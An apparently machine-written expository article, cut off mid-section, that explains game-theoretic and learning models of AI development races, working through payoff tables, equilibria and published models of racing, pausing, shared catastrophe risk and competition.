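# Game theory and machine learning as tools for modelling competition in AI development

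## Games, equilibrium and learning rules

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. John von Neumann's early work on it, from 1928, dealt with parlour games, and researchers have since applied it to elections, wage bargaining, markets and arms races. It also fits competition in AI development, where what a company gains by cutting back on testing to release a model sooner depends on whether its rivals do the same. Similarly, the results of a government's decision about how tightly to regulate its AI industry depend on what other governments decide. Researchers speak of an AI race when companies or states gain by advancing AI faster than their rivals, often sacrificing some safety.

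Machine learning, the building of programs that improve with data or experience, is useful here because most realistic races are too large to solve by hand, and because real competitors rarely calculate their best move in advance. They try something, watch what happens and adjust. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), game theory specifies what a rational outcome is, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) specifies a procedure by which a player could reach it.

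### The rules of a small race

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as two or more players, a set of strategies for each, and payoffs, which are numbers representing how good each outcome is for each player. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) designed such a game for an experiment with paid participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. The game models an AI race and is small enough to work through with pencil and paper.

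The players are two companies. In every round each company chooses Safe or Unsafe development without knowing what the other is choosing. Safe moves a company forward one step and Unsafe moves it one and a half. Each round also pays a small amount, which depends on both choices:

| Own choice | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

These numbers come from dividing 4 between the companies each round in proportion to their speed, then subtracting 1 from the share of any company that plays Safe. An Unsafe company facing a Safe one therefore gets 1.5/2.5 of the 4, which is 2.4.

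The race lasts at least five rounds and ends with probability 0.2 after the fifth and each later round, so the average length is nine rounds and nobody knows which round will be the last. The company with the most steps then wins a prize of 100, and tied companies get 50 each. A winner or tied winner may suffer a setback and lose everything, including its round payoffs. The probability of a setback is a fixed maximum (10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game) multiplied by the share of rounds in which that company played Unsafe. For example, a company that wins the 60 percent version after playing Unsafe in half its rounds has a 30 percent chance of ending with nothing. A company that loses the race cannot suffer a setback and keeps its round payoffs.

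### From rules to a payoff table

A strategy is a rule that specifies what a player does in every situation the game can reach. Machine-learning researchers call this a policy. For example, "play Unsafe whenever behind, otherwise Safe" is a strategy, while playing Unsafe in round three is a single move. The two simplest strategies in this race are Always Safe and Always Unsafe, and a short calculation from the published rules gives their average payoffs.

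If both companies always play Safe, they tie, run no risk and collect 1 per round for nine rounds, so each gets 50 + 9 = 59. A company that always plays Safe against a rival that always plays Unsafe loses the race and gets 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. The rival wins 100 + 9 × 2.4 = 121.6, but it bears the maximum risk because it played Unsafe in every round, and it keeps the money with probability 90, 40 or 10 percent. If both companies always play Unsafe, they tie at 50 + 9 × 2 = 68 each, and each bears the same maximum risk.

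| Own strategy against rival's | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe against Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Unsafe against Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

### Best responses, dominance and equilibrium

A best response is the strategy with the highest payoff for a player, given what the others do. At 10 percent risk, Unsafe is the best response to both a Safe rival (a payoff of 109.4, versus 59 for Safe) and an Unsafe rival (61.2 versus 5.4). Unsafe is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it has a higher payoff than the alternative whatever the rival does. A company with a dominant strategy doesn't need to predict its rival's choice.

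At 60 percent no strategy is dominant. Safe now gives a higher payoff against a Safe rival (59 against 48.6), but Unsafe is still better against an Unsafe rival (27.2 against 5.4). A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. This version of the race has two in pure strategies, which involve no randomising: both companies play Safe, or both play Unsafe. Each company's payoff is more than twice as high in the Safe equilibrium, but neither can get there alone from the Unsafe one. The textbook example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a deer only together, and a hunter who doubts the other's resolve does better to hunt a hare.

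The 90 percent version has the same two equilibria, but the Unsafe one depends on a small difference in payoffs, 6.8 for Unsafe against 5.4 for Safe. The 6.8 is an average of a one-in-ten chance of about 68 and a nine-in-ten chance of nothing. A company that is even mildly risk-averse might well prefer the 5.4, which a setback can't reduce, and for that company the Unsafe equilibrium would disappear.

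Fernández Domingos and Han calculate how the equilibria change as the maximum risk rises, for companies restricted to these two strategies. Below 51.5 percent, mutual Unsafe play is the only equilibrium. Between 51.5 and 92.1 percent, both mutual Unsafe and mutual Safe play are equilibria, and above 92.1 percent only mutual Safe play is. They also find that two Safe companies earn more than two Unsafe ones once the maximum risk passes 13.2 percent. Between 13.2 and 51.5 percent, the race is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which both players do worse by following their dominant strategies than they would if neither did. At 30 percent, each company earns 47.6 if both play Unsafe and 59 if both play Safe, but a company that plays Unsafe against a Safe one earns 85.1.

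Writers on AI races usually have something like this middle band in mind, but none of the experiment's three versions falls inside it. At 10 percent, both companies do slightly better by racing than by holding back. The round payoffs alone create no dilemma either, since two Unsafe companies get 2 each per round and two Safe companies get 1 each. Any conflict between private and joint interest comes from the prize and the setback at the end.

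### Mixed strategies

Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would have won by switching, so no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, showing heads or tails with equal probability. A strategy that picks among pure strategies with fixed probabilities is called a mixed strategy. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies.

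The example race has a mixed equilibrium at 60 percent risk, alongside the two pure ones. Let q be the probability that the rival plays Always Safe. Playing Safe gives an average payoff of 59q + 5.4(1 − q), and playing Unsafe gives 48.6q + 27.2(1 − q). The two are equal when q is about 0.68. If both companies play Safe with that probability, neither can gain by changing its strategy.

In such equilibria, each player's mix depends on the opponent's incentives, not the player's own, a peculiar feature that *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) uses as the basis of an experiment. At 90 percent risk in the race, the same equation gives q of about 0.03. Making Unsafe development far more dangerous therefore reduces the probability of Safe play from 68 percent to 3 percent, because a rival with strong reasons to be Safe needs only a small chance that the other player will be Safe to be indifferent between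 the two options. The arithmetic is right, but the result is hard to believe as a forecast of what companies would do, and the learning rules discussed below give a reason to discard it.

### Repetition

The calculations so far assume that each company picks one behaviour for the whole race. In a repeated game, the same players meet round after round, so a company can base its next move on its rival's last one. This can change which outcomes are stable.

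In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. If both players know which round is the last, they defect in it because no later round remains in which to punish defection. Cooperating in the previous round therefore can't influence the last one, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. If they don't know when the game will end, a player can cooperate on the understanding that a single defection will end cooperation for good. Defecting then gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, so it is not worthwhile if the players expect at least one more round on average, which is the case when each round is followed by another with probability one half or more. More generally, by the folk theorem, a very large range of outcomes can be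 an equilibrium if players care enough about the future, so the theory gives much less definite predictions for repeated games.

The example race is not strictly a repeated game, since progress and risk carry over from round to round, but the same logic applies. Suppose one company always plays Safe in a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent. If its rival plays Unsafe in round one and Safe afterwards, the rival finishes half a step ahead and collects 100 + 2.4 + 8 = 110.4, with a setback risk of one ninth of 90 percent, or 10 percent. The rival's expected payoff is about 99, against roughly 59 for staying Safe throughout. Mutual Always Safe is therefore an equilibrium in the two-strategy table but not when companies can also switch between Safe and Unsafe during the race.

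Suppose instead that the other company starts Safe and then copies its rival's previous move. It answers an Unsafe opening with an Unsafe round and catches up. The company that opened Unsafe now ties, collecting 50 + 10 = 60 before risk and 54 in expectation, so it loses the advantage that the same opening would give it against an unconditionally safe rival. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival after a fixed first move. At 90 percent risk, the only equilibrium they found was for both companies to start Safe and then copy.

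### Where adaptation leads

The definition of equilibrium does not explain how companies would reach one. Fudenberg and Levine (2016) report in *Whither Game Theory?* that most economists now think equilibrium results from learning, imitation or evolution rather than calculation. Their example is rush-hour traffic. Commuters do not work out everyone else's rational route choices, but through trial and error they spread across the roads until hardly anyone could save time by switching. In laboratory games, people's first choices seldom resemble an equilibrium, but in many games play moves towards one with practice.

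A learning rule is a procedure by which a player changes its strategy based on experience. One of the oldest is fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951. The player forecasts the rival's next move from how often the rival has chosen each action so far, then plays the best response to that forecast.

Suppose two companies run the 60 percent race repeatedly, each choosing Always Safe or Always Unsafe for the whole race. Each forecasts the probability that its rival will play Safe from the share of past races in which the rival did so. From the calculation above, Safe is the best response when this forecast exceeds 67.8 percent. If each company remembers its rival playing Safe in three of four past races, the forecast is 75 percent. Both play Safe, the record rises to four in five and then five in six, and both keep playing Safe. If each remembers two Safe races in three, the forecast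 is 66.7 percent. Both play Unsafe, the forecast falls to 50 percent and then 40 percent, and both keep playing Unsafe. If one company remembers three Safe races in four and the other remembers two in three, the first plays Safe and loses the first race. They swap roles in the second race, and both play Unsafe from the third onwards.

The same two outcomes are stable at 60 and at 90 percent maximum risk, but the two versions differ greatly under fictitious play. At 90 percent, Safe is the best response if a company thinks the chance that its rival will choose Safe is above about 3 percent, so a company that has seen its rival choose Safe in one race in twenty will still choose Safe. An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a learning rule reaches it, and raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent makes the Safe equilibrium's basin much larger. The mixed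 equilibrium is the boundary between the two basins. A small push in either direction sends both companies away from it, so its odd prediction about riskier races matters little.

Learning can also settle on an outcome that need not be a Nash equilibrium. In what Fudenberg and Levine call a self-confirming equilibrium, everyone's beliefs agree with what they observe, but someone can still hold a mistaken belief about an action nobody tries. Their example is the US Federal Reserve in the 1960s, which on their account tolerated high inflation because it wrongly believed that low inflation would bring high unemployment. As long as the Fed kept inflation high, it saw no evidence against this belief. An AI company that has never slowed down could be in the same position, because it has no evidence of whether its rivals would have slowed down too.

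The speed of learning also matters. Fudenberg and Levine estimate that the Fed took four decades to correct its mistake, whereas the passengers of United Airlines Flight 93 on September 11, 2001 abandoned the long-established practice of complying with hijackers within about half an hour. A theory of where adaptation ends up is of limited use if the race is over first, and Fudenberg and Levine say that too little is known about how fast people learn. Adaptation may also never settle. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists feedback loops, cycles and chaos among the dangers of AI systems that keep adapting to one another.

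### Three roles for machine learning

One use of machine learning is to find strategies. The table above is short because it includes only two. A rule that can react to everything the rival has done needs a first move, a second move for each of two possible histories, a third for each of four, and so on. That comes to 31 instructions for the first five rounds alone, and more than two billion different rules. These are too many to tabulate, so researchers train a program to look for strategies that earn high payoffs against given opponents. They can then build what Garrido-Merchán and others call an empirical game, a payoff table estimated by simulating a limited set of strategies against one another. Fernández Domingos and Han needed simulation even for their two copying strategies, and ran 10,000 races for each pairing that involved one. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*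 (2020) lists this use as the field's "computational" agenda, in which the path the program takes during training doesn't matter in itself. A better response may exist even if training doesn't find one.

When the aim is to describe how real actors adapt, the path of their behaviour over time matters most. In 1995, Roth and Erev borrowed a rule from psychology in which a player becomes more likely to repeat an action the higher its payoff was, and economists have since fitted variants of it to laboratory data. The details of the setting matter a good deal. In one bidding experiment that Fudenberg and Levine discuss, the equilibrium bid was 3 but average bids settled at 5.18, apparently because participants gave most of the weight to their last two results. When the experimenters showed people the average of ten results instead of each result separately, bids converged on the equilibrium. A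 company's board mostly reads summaries, so it is probably closer to the people who saw averages, and a learning rule fitted to individuals playing round by round may describe it badly.

Machine learning models can also act as players. A language model, an AI system trained on text, can read the rules and the state of a race and reply with a move. Researchers can therefore run many races with little effort and vary the wording, the stakes or the number of companies. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had several language models play the example race, which they extended to as many as five companies. *Do Language Models Mix?* tests models on a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes. These models did not learn their behaviour by playing the race, and their developers did not fit them to data on how companies behave. A valid move is also weak evidence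 that a model has understood the game, so Pham and colleagues checked whether a model could keep track of the race and calculate payoffs before they interpreted its play.

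## Models where each side sets its speed once

In the example race, companies choose again in every round. In many other models of AI competition, each side picks a level of speed or caution at the start and keeps it until somebody finishes. Fernández Domingos and Han designed their race so that a setback hurts only the company that took the risk, which they list among the study's limitations because many real safety failures also harm outsiders. In most of the models below, a catastrophe ruins everyone. Whether racing is worthwhile then depends on how much each side minds losing and on whether one side's caution makes a catastrophe less likely while the other side races.

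### Skill minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race model that much of the later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams and ranges from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

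Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If all n teams use the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Each win it takes from a rival is worth s × e, because the AI is safe with probability s, and winning is then worth e more than losing. The team also runs an extra risk ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en. More teams and more enmity both raise the risk. A larger μ lowers it, because the outcome then depends more on skill, so skipping precautions gains little.

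Information changes the result in a less obvious way. A team that knows only its own capability x chooses safety x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams gamble and strong ones are careful. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead allows: the gap to the runner-up divided by e. Putting μ = 2 into the formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

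| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Two ignorant teams take full precautions here, so information can only make them less careful, as when a team learns that it is weak or that its rival is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues find that ignorance is the safest condition throughout, though full publicity can be safer than private knowledge when both μ and e are low. They also find that adding teams, which usually increases the danger, can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals.

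This model is not enough to conclude that AI companies should hide their progress, because each team's capability is fixed from the start and the teams can't use what they know to reach an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues themselves point out that secrecy gets in the way of trust.

### Two countries and a shared cost

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a game between two countries. They define AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either Baseline development or Accelerated development, which sacrifices some risk mitigation for speed. Exactly one country arrives first and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If both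 choose the same speed, each has an even chance of arriving first. If only one accelerates, the other arrives first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose an amount c, which covers dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

If the rival stays at Baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. That is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and it costs c. If the rival accelerates, both countries pay c whatever the other one does, so accelerating has the same benefit and no further cost. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, the benefit is 20, and a country's payoffs are:

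| Own choice, rival's choice | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, Baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated, Baseline | 70 | 50 |
| Baseline, Accelerated | 30 | 10 |
| Accelerated, Accelerated | 50 | 30 |

Accelerating is dominant when c is below 20, which makes the race a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the race becomes a stag hunt when c is above 20. Both countries accelerating is an equilibrium however large c is, because restraint does not avoid c when the rival accelerates.

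This depends on the assumption that a single accelerating country causes the full cost c, which Abraham and colleagues list as something future work could change. If a second accelerating country added more than 20 to the cost in this example, the best response to an accelerating rival would be restraint.

They also extend the model over time. In each round AGI arrives with probability 1 − p, and otherwise the countries receive an interim return from ordinary progress in AI. If each country commits to one speed until the end, mutual restraint can be an equilibrium even in the dilemma, provided that restraint brings a higher interim return than accelerating alone. With c = 10 and a one-in-ten chance of AGI per round, the difference would have to be about 1.1 per round. This is a demanding condition, since a country with better AI would normally expect a higher return.

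The threat that sustains cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma works better. If either country breaks an arrangement to stay at Baseline, both accelerate for good. Leaving interim returns aside, a country that breaks the arrangement has an advantage for only one round, worth (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B), and then races on equal terms with c certain to follow. Restraint is stable if c is larger than that advantage. With c = 10, the chance of AGI arriving within a round must be below one half. A round is the time a country takes to notice that its rival has accelerated and respond. Better verification shortens that time, which makes restraint easier to sustain even though A, B and c are unchanged.

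### Changing the payoffs one at a time

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is not in a state's interest, even if that state is likely to win. It starts with the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to have in mind and revises them in three steps. Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their size.

| Stage of the argument | Race alone | Neither races | Both race | Hold back alone |
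|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Mutual racing is more dangerous than advocates think | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The first revision reflects a range of catastrophic risks. Getting AI to act as its developers intend would address only one of them, a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. It would not by itself prevent misuse by whoever controls the AI, or a preventive war by a country that fears losing the race. AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence by revealing where submarines are. Racing leaves less time for laws and treaties. It also undermines safety research, because a test showing that a model is dangerous is of little use if the developer won't stop for fear of falling behind.

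In the second revision, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner would get a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. A small lead may not be enough, and a rival that falls behind can steal the model or sabotage the project. Self-improving AI could quickly turn a small lead into a huge one, but they argue that such rapid development also makes loss of control more likely, in which case no country has the advantage. The last revision adds the benefits of joint safety rules, shared research and verification.

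Reducing the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 leaves the order of the payoffs unchanged, so the race is still a Prisoner's Dilemma with a worse outcome. Reducing the payoff for lone racing to 3 creates a tie, and racing is still never worse than holding back. Only the last step produces a stag hunt. The argument about risk would be stronger if it also lowered the payoff for racing alone, since a lone racer cuts corners too. Abraham and colleagues subtract c from that payoff, so a large c turns their dilemma into a stag hunt.

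In all four rows, the best response to a rival that races is to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic and argue that holding back makes a rival less likely to race, while racing may cause the race that the state feared. They also acknowledge that extinction could be much worse than domination by a rival. If mutual racing were worth less than 0 in the last row, holding back would be the best choice whatever the rival did.

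### When a pause is the best response

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states developing superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. Each state chooses to race or to pause. Each values its own safe win at 1, its rival's safe win at 1 − W, and loss of control at −C. A state that wins after racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, while a state that wins after pausing has no such risk.

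A logistic contest function turns a state's capability lead into a chance of winning. If both states make the same choice, a state with a lead of Δ wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where σ measures how much luck matters. A state that races while its rival pauses adds 0.15 to its lead, equal to the amount of safety it gives up. If the states are equally capable and σ is 0.1, this raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent.

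Suppose also that W = 1, so that losing safely is worth nothing. The formulas that Roussel and colleagues derive then give three ranges for two equal states:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the game is a stag hunt.
- If C is above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

The last range has no counterpart in the RAND model, where a state that pauses while its rival races doesn't reduce the harm at all, so no level of danger makes pausing worthwhile. Here, a state that pauses against a racing rival still wins 18 percent of the time, and those wins are safe. Pausing therefore reduces the overall risk of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 percent, which is worth the likely defeat if catastrophe is bad enough.

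Roussel and colleagues emphasise that they allow C to exceed 1, whereas Armstrong and colleagues give disaster a payoff of 0. This difference is smaller than it looks, because adding a constant to every payoff, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change which strategy is best. Payoffs of 1, 1 − W and −C are equivalent to 1, 1 − W/(1 + C) and 0, which is the older scale with enmity equal to W/(1 + C). Both models therefore depend on how bad defeat is compared with disaster. On the older scale, a mutual pause between equals becomes possible once enmity falls below about 0.39, and it is the only equilibrium below about 0.10.

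If one state has a lead of 0.2 and C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, while the laggard races to catch up. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion". At higher values of C both states pause, so a lead can remove the bad equilibrium that equal states face.

A pause is easier to sustain when luck plays a larger role. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds for equal states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. One of the two states always wins in Roussel and colleagues' formula, so σ measures uncertainty about which state wins, although they interpret it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

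They also argue that governments and the public see loss of control as increasingly costly, citing open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments set up from 2023 onwards. This evidence shows growing concern, but it can't establish whether any government's C is nearer to 1 or to 9, and the prediction depends on that value.

### A shared hazard and a contest for a prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lets companies choose from a continuous range of speeds and gives its results in months and percentages. Each of three companies decides what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts with AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists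 in every field. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the companies do.

The hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. Part of it comes from using an AI of a given capability, and the risk from this part accumulates each month the AI is in use. The rest comes from each increase in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both parts, and a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Slower development therefore means more months of exposure but also more safety knowledge at each stage. In Gan's main calculation, the extra knowledge lowers the risk by more than the extra exposure raises it.

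The three companies' hazards add up, and a catastrophe at any one of them destroys the stakes of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, each company keeps its basic value and one wins a commercial prize. The chance of winning follows a logistic rule, this time based on arrival dates. A company that arrives one year before two tied rivals wins with probability 55 percent, compared with one third if all three arrive together.

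Let V be the reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay. Gan compares what it takes for that month to be worthwhile under a common rule and in a race:

1. Under a common rule, all companies wait together. They gain the whole of V and nobody loses ground in the contest, so the only cost is the discount rate r, 0.25 percent a month. Waiting is worthwhile if V is at least r.
2. A company that waits alone removes only its own share of the hazard, V/N, where N is the number of companies.
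3. It pays r and also loses some of its chance of the prize. This second cost is κ(N − 1)π/N, where κ measures how much a month's lead matters (0.075) and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain (one half).
4. Multiplying both sides by N, the company waits only if V is at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π. With three companies that is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month.

A racing company therefore demands 33 times as much safety from a month's delay as the industry would if it acted together. This produces very different speeds:

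| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Catastrophe risk is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule. The share of this gap that the contest explains depends on whether the contest is removed first or second. Removing it first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the gap. If each company first has to count all the hazard it adds, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. Neither order is the correct one, because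 the two forces reinforce each other. A company that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates will respond more strongly to any reward for speed, including the prize.

The common rule amounts to an almost complete halt for years. After 69 months, computing power has doubled more than eleven times, so 0.06 percent of it is more than the companies' entire initial supply. The result assumes that someone keeps paying for that growth while capability research barely uses it. Gan also considers a rule that can delay arrival by at most 12 months. Under this rule, the takeoff period lasts 30 months and the probability of catastrophe is 47 percent.

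If only one company adopts the common rule's 0.06 percent, its rivals slow down from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, a reduction about a quarter as large as when the rule binds everyone. A voluntary agreement would not last, since each company would gain by speeding up again.

Open source has a much larger effect in its ideal form, in which every company publishes its capability findings at once. No company can get ahead, so the contest disappears. Because each company's research also advances all the others, each must weigh the whole hazard against its own gain from arriving earlier. Companies then choose the same slow pace as under the common rule. Gan notes that real releases come late and leave some research private, and that foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, could use whatever is published. The result is better read as explaining why companies race than as supporting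 full publication.

### What Gan's numbers rest on

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, and describes them as scenario judgments, not estimates. A third figure from the same example, a 40 percent risk under strict regulation, determines how quickly safety research reduces risk.

The 50 percent research share is also an assumption. Gan sets κ to whatever value makes racing companies choose that share. At that share, V is 8.3 percent a month. The discount rate and the uncounted hazard explain 0.75 percentage points of this, and the rest must come from the contest. Much of the contest's importance therefore follows from the assumed share.

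The contest explains less of the gap when the danger is lower. If racing at full speed carries a 25 percent risk, the contest explains 69 percent of the gap when removed first, 20 percent when removed second and 44 percent on average. Below a risk of about 11.8 percent, no value of κ fits, because companies would choose more than 50 percent research even without a prize. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent, which would be below this threshold. But those estimates aren't conditional on a full-speed takeoff, and Gan argues that the relevant figure should be higher.

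The calibration also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because long exposure then matters more and delay reduces the hazard less. Companies still race in this case if κ stays at 0.075. With a 12-month takeoff, they devote 95 percent of their computing power, the maximum possible, to capability research.

### The White House Accord

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The companies committed to internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. Each company gains as much from speeding up as before, so in the model the accord doesn't slow the race. Turning the same commitments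 into law wouldn't slow it either.

Audits could still reduce the danger by making companies invest more in safety. Gan calculates that if every company raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, they would race harder, putting the remaining 75 percent into capability research and none into serving customers. The risk would fall from 75 to about 54 percent, compared with 4 percent for the same safety effort under a common rule.

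That response probably overstates what companies would do, because Gan's model gives them no income from customers during the takeoff period and so no reason to keep serving them. The model also does not cover how well auditors detect problems, which is the accord's main purpose. Its more reliable implication is that safety commitments do not change the reward for speed.

### How many competitors

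Gan finds that competition speeds up the race. With two companies instead of three, the takeoff period lasts about 28 months and the risk is 53 percent. With four or five, it lasts less than 15 months and the risk is 81 percent. These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each company instead adds its own fixed hazard, companies may do less research as rivals enter, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

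Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. Their firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises the chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an account by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The same reasoning makes acceleration the best response to an accelerating rival in the RAND model.

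The effect of policies that limit access to computing power also depends on the critical number. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend part of the extra on safety, but the effect on risk reverses above the critical number. Limiting resources could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests having fewer competitors and giving each more support.

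Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic than Gan about restraint by a single firm. In their model, a firm that credibly commits to a slower and safer approach leads its rivals to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with the value that companies keep anyway, and speed up if it is small. Gan's main calculation falls on the boundary between these cases, where a slight slowdown by one company has no effect on the others.

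Competition can also increase spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies firms that build products on another company's language model and pay for the accidents these products cause, for example when a travel agency's chatbot gives customers bad legal advice. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, so competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profits. The company that supplies the model may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full benefit. Tsoy limits the analysis to lower-impact errors of this kind. In a catastrophe that ruined every firm at once, careful firms would have no sales to gain.

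## Models where rivals react over time

In Gan's model, a company sets its speed once, so it can't make its caution depend on what its rivals do. If companies can instead watch one another and change speed as they go, the threat of a faster race can restrain them, much as the threat of punishment does in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

The threat must be credible, meaning that racing must be the best response once a rival has broken away. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response after every possible history of play, so no player relies on an empty threat.

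### States and Markov strategies

Strategies that depend on the whole history are hard to analyse, so researchers often limit players to Markov strategies, in which each move depends only on the current state. The state summarises everything in the past that still affects future payoffs. In the example race, it consists of the round number, both companies' steps and the money each has earned. "Play Unsafe whenever behind" is a Markov strategy, but copying the rival's last move is not, because companies can reach the same state through different last moves.

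A Markov perfect equilibrium is a set of Markov strategies that are best responses to one another from every state, including states that the players would never reach by following them. Players in such an equilibrium can respond to a rival that has pulled ahead, because its lead is part of the state, but they can't punish a past offence that didn't affect the current state.

### A race against a safety threshold

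In 2026, several AI company leaders called for slower development. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. In the model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and a firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

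There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it there is a hazard, which may jump at the threshold and may grow as the firm moves further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Because the hazard depends on position and not on speed, a firm that pauses above the threshold remains in danger until safety catches up.

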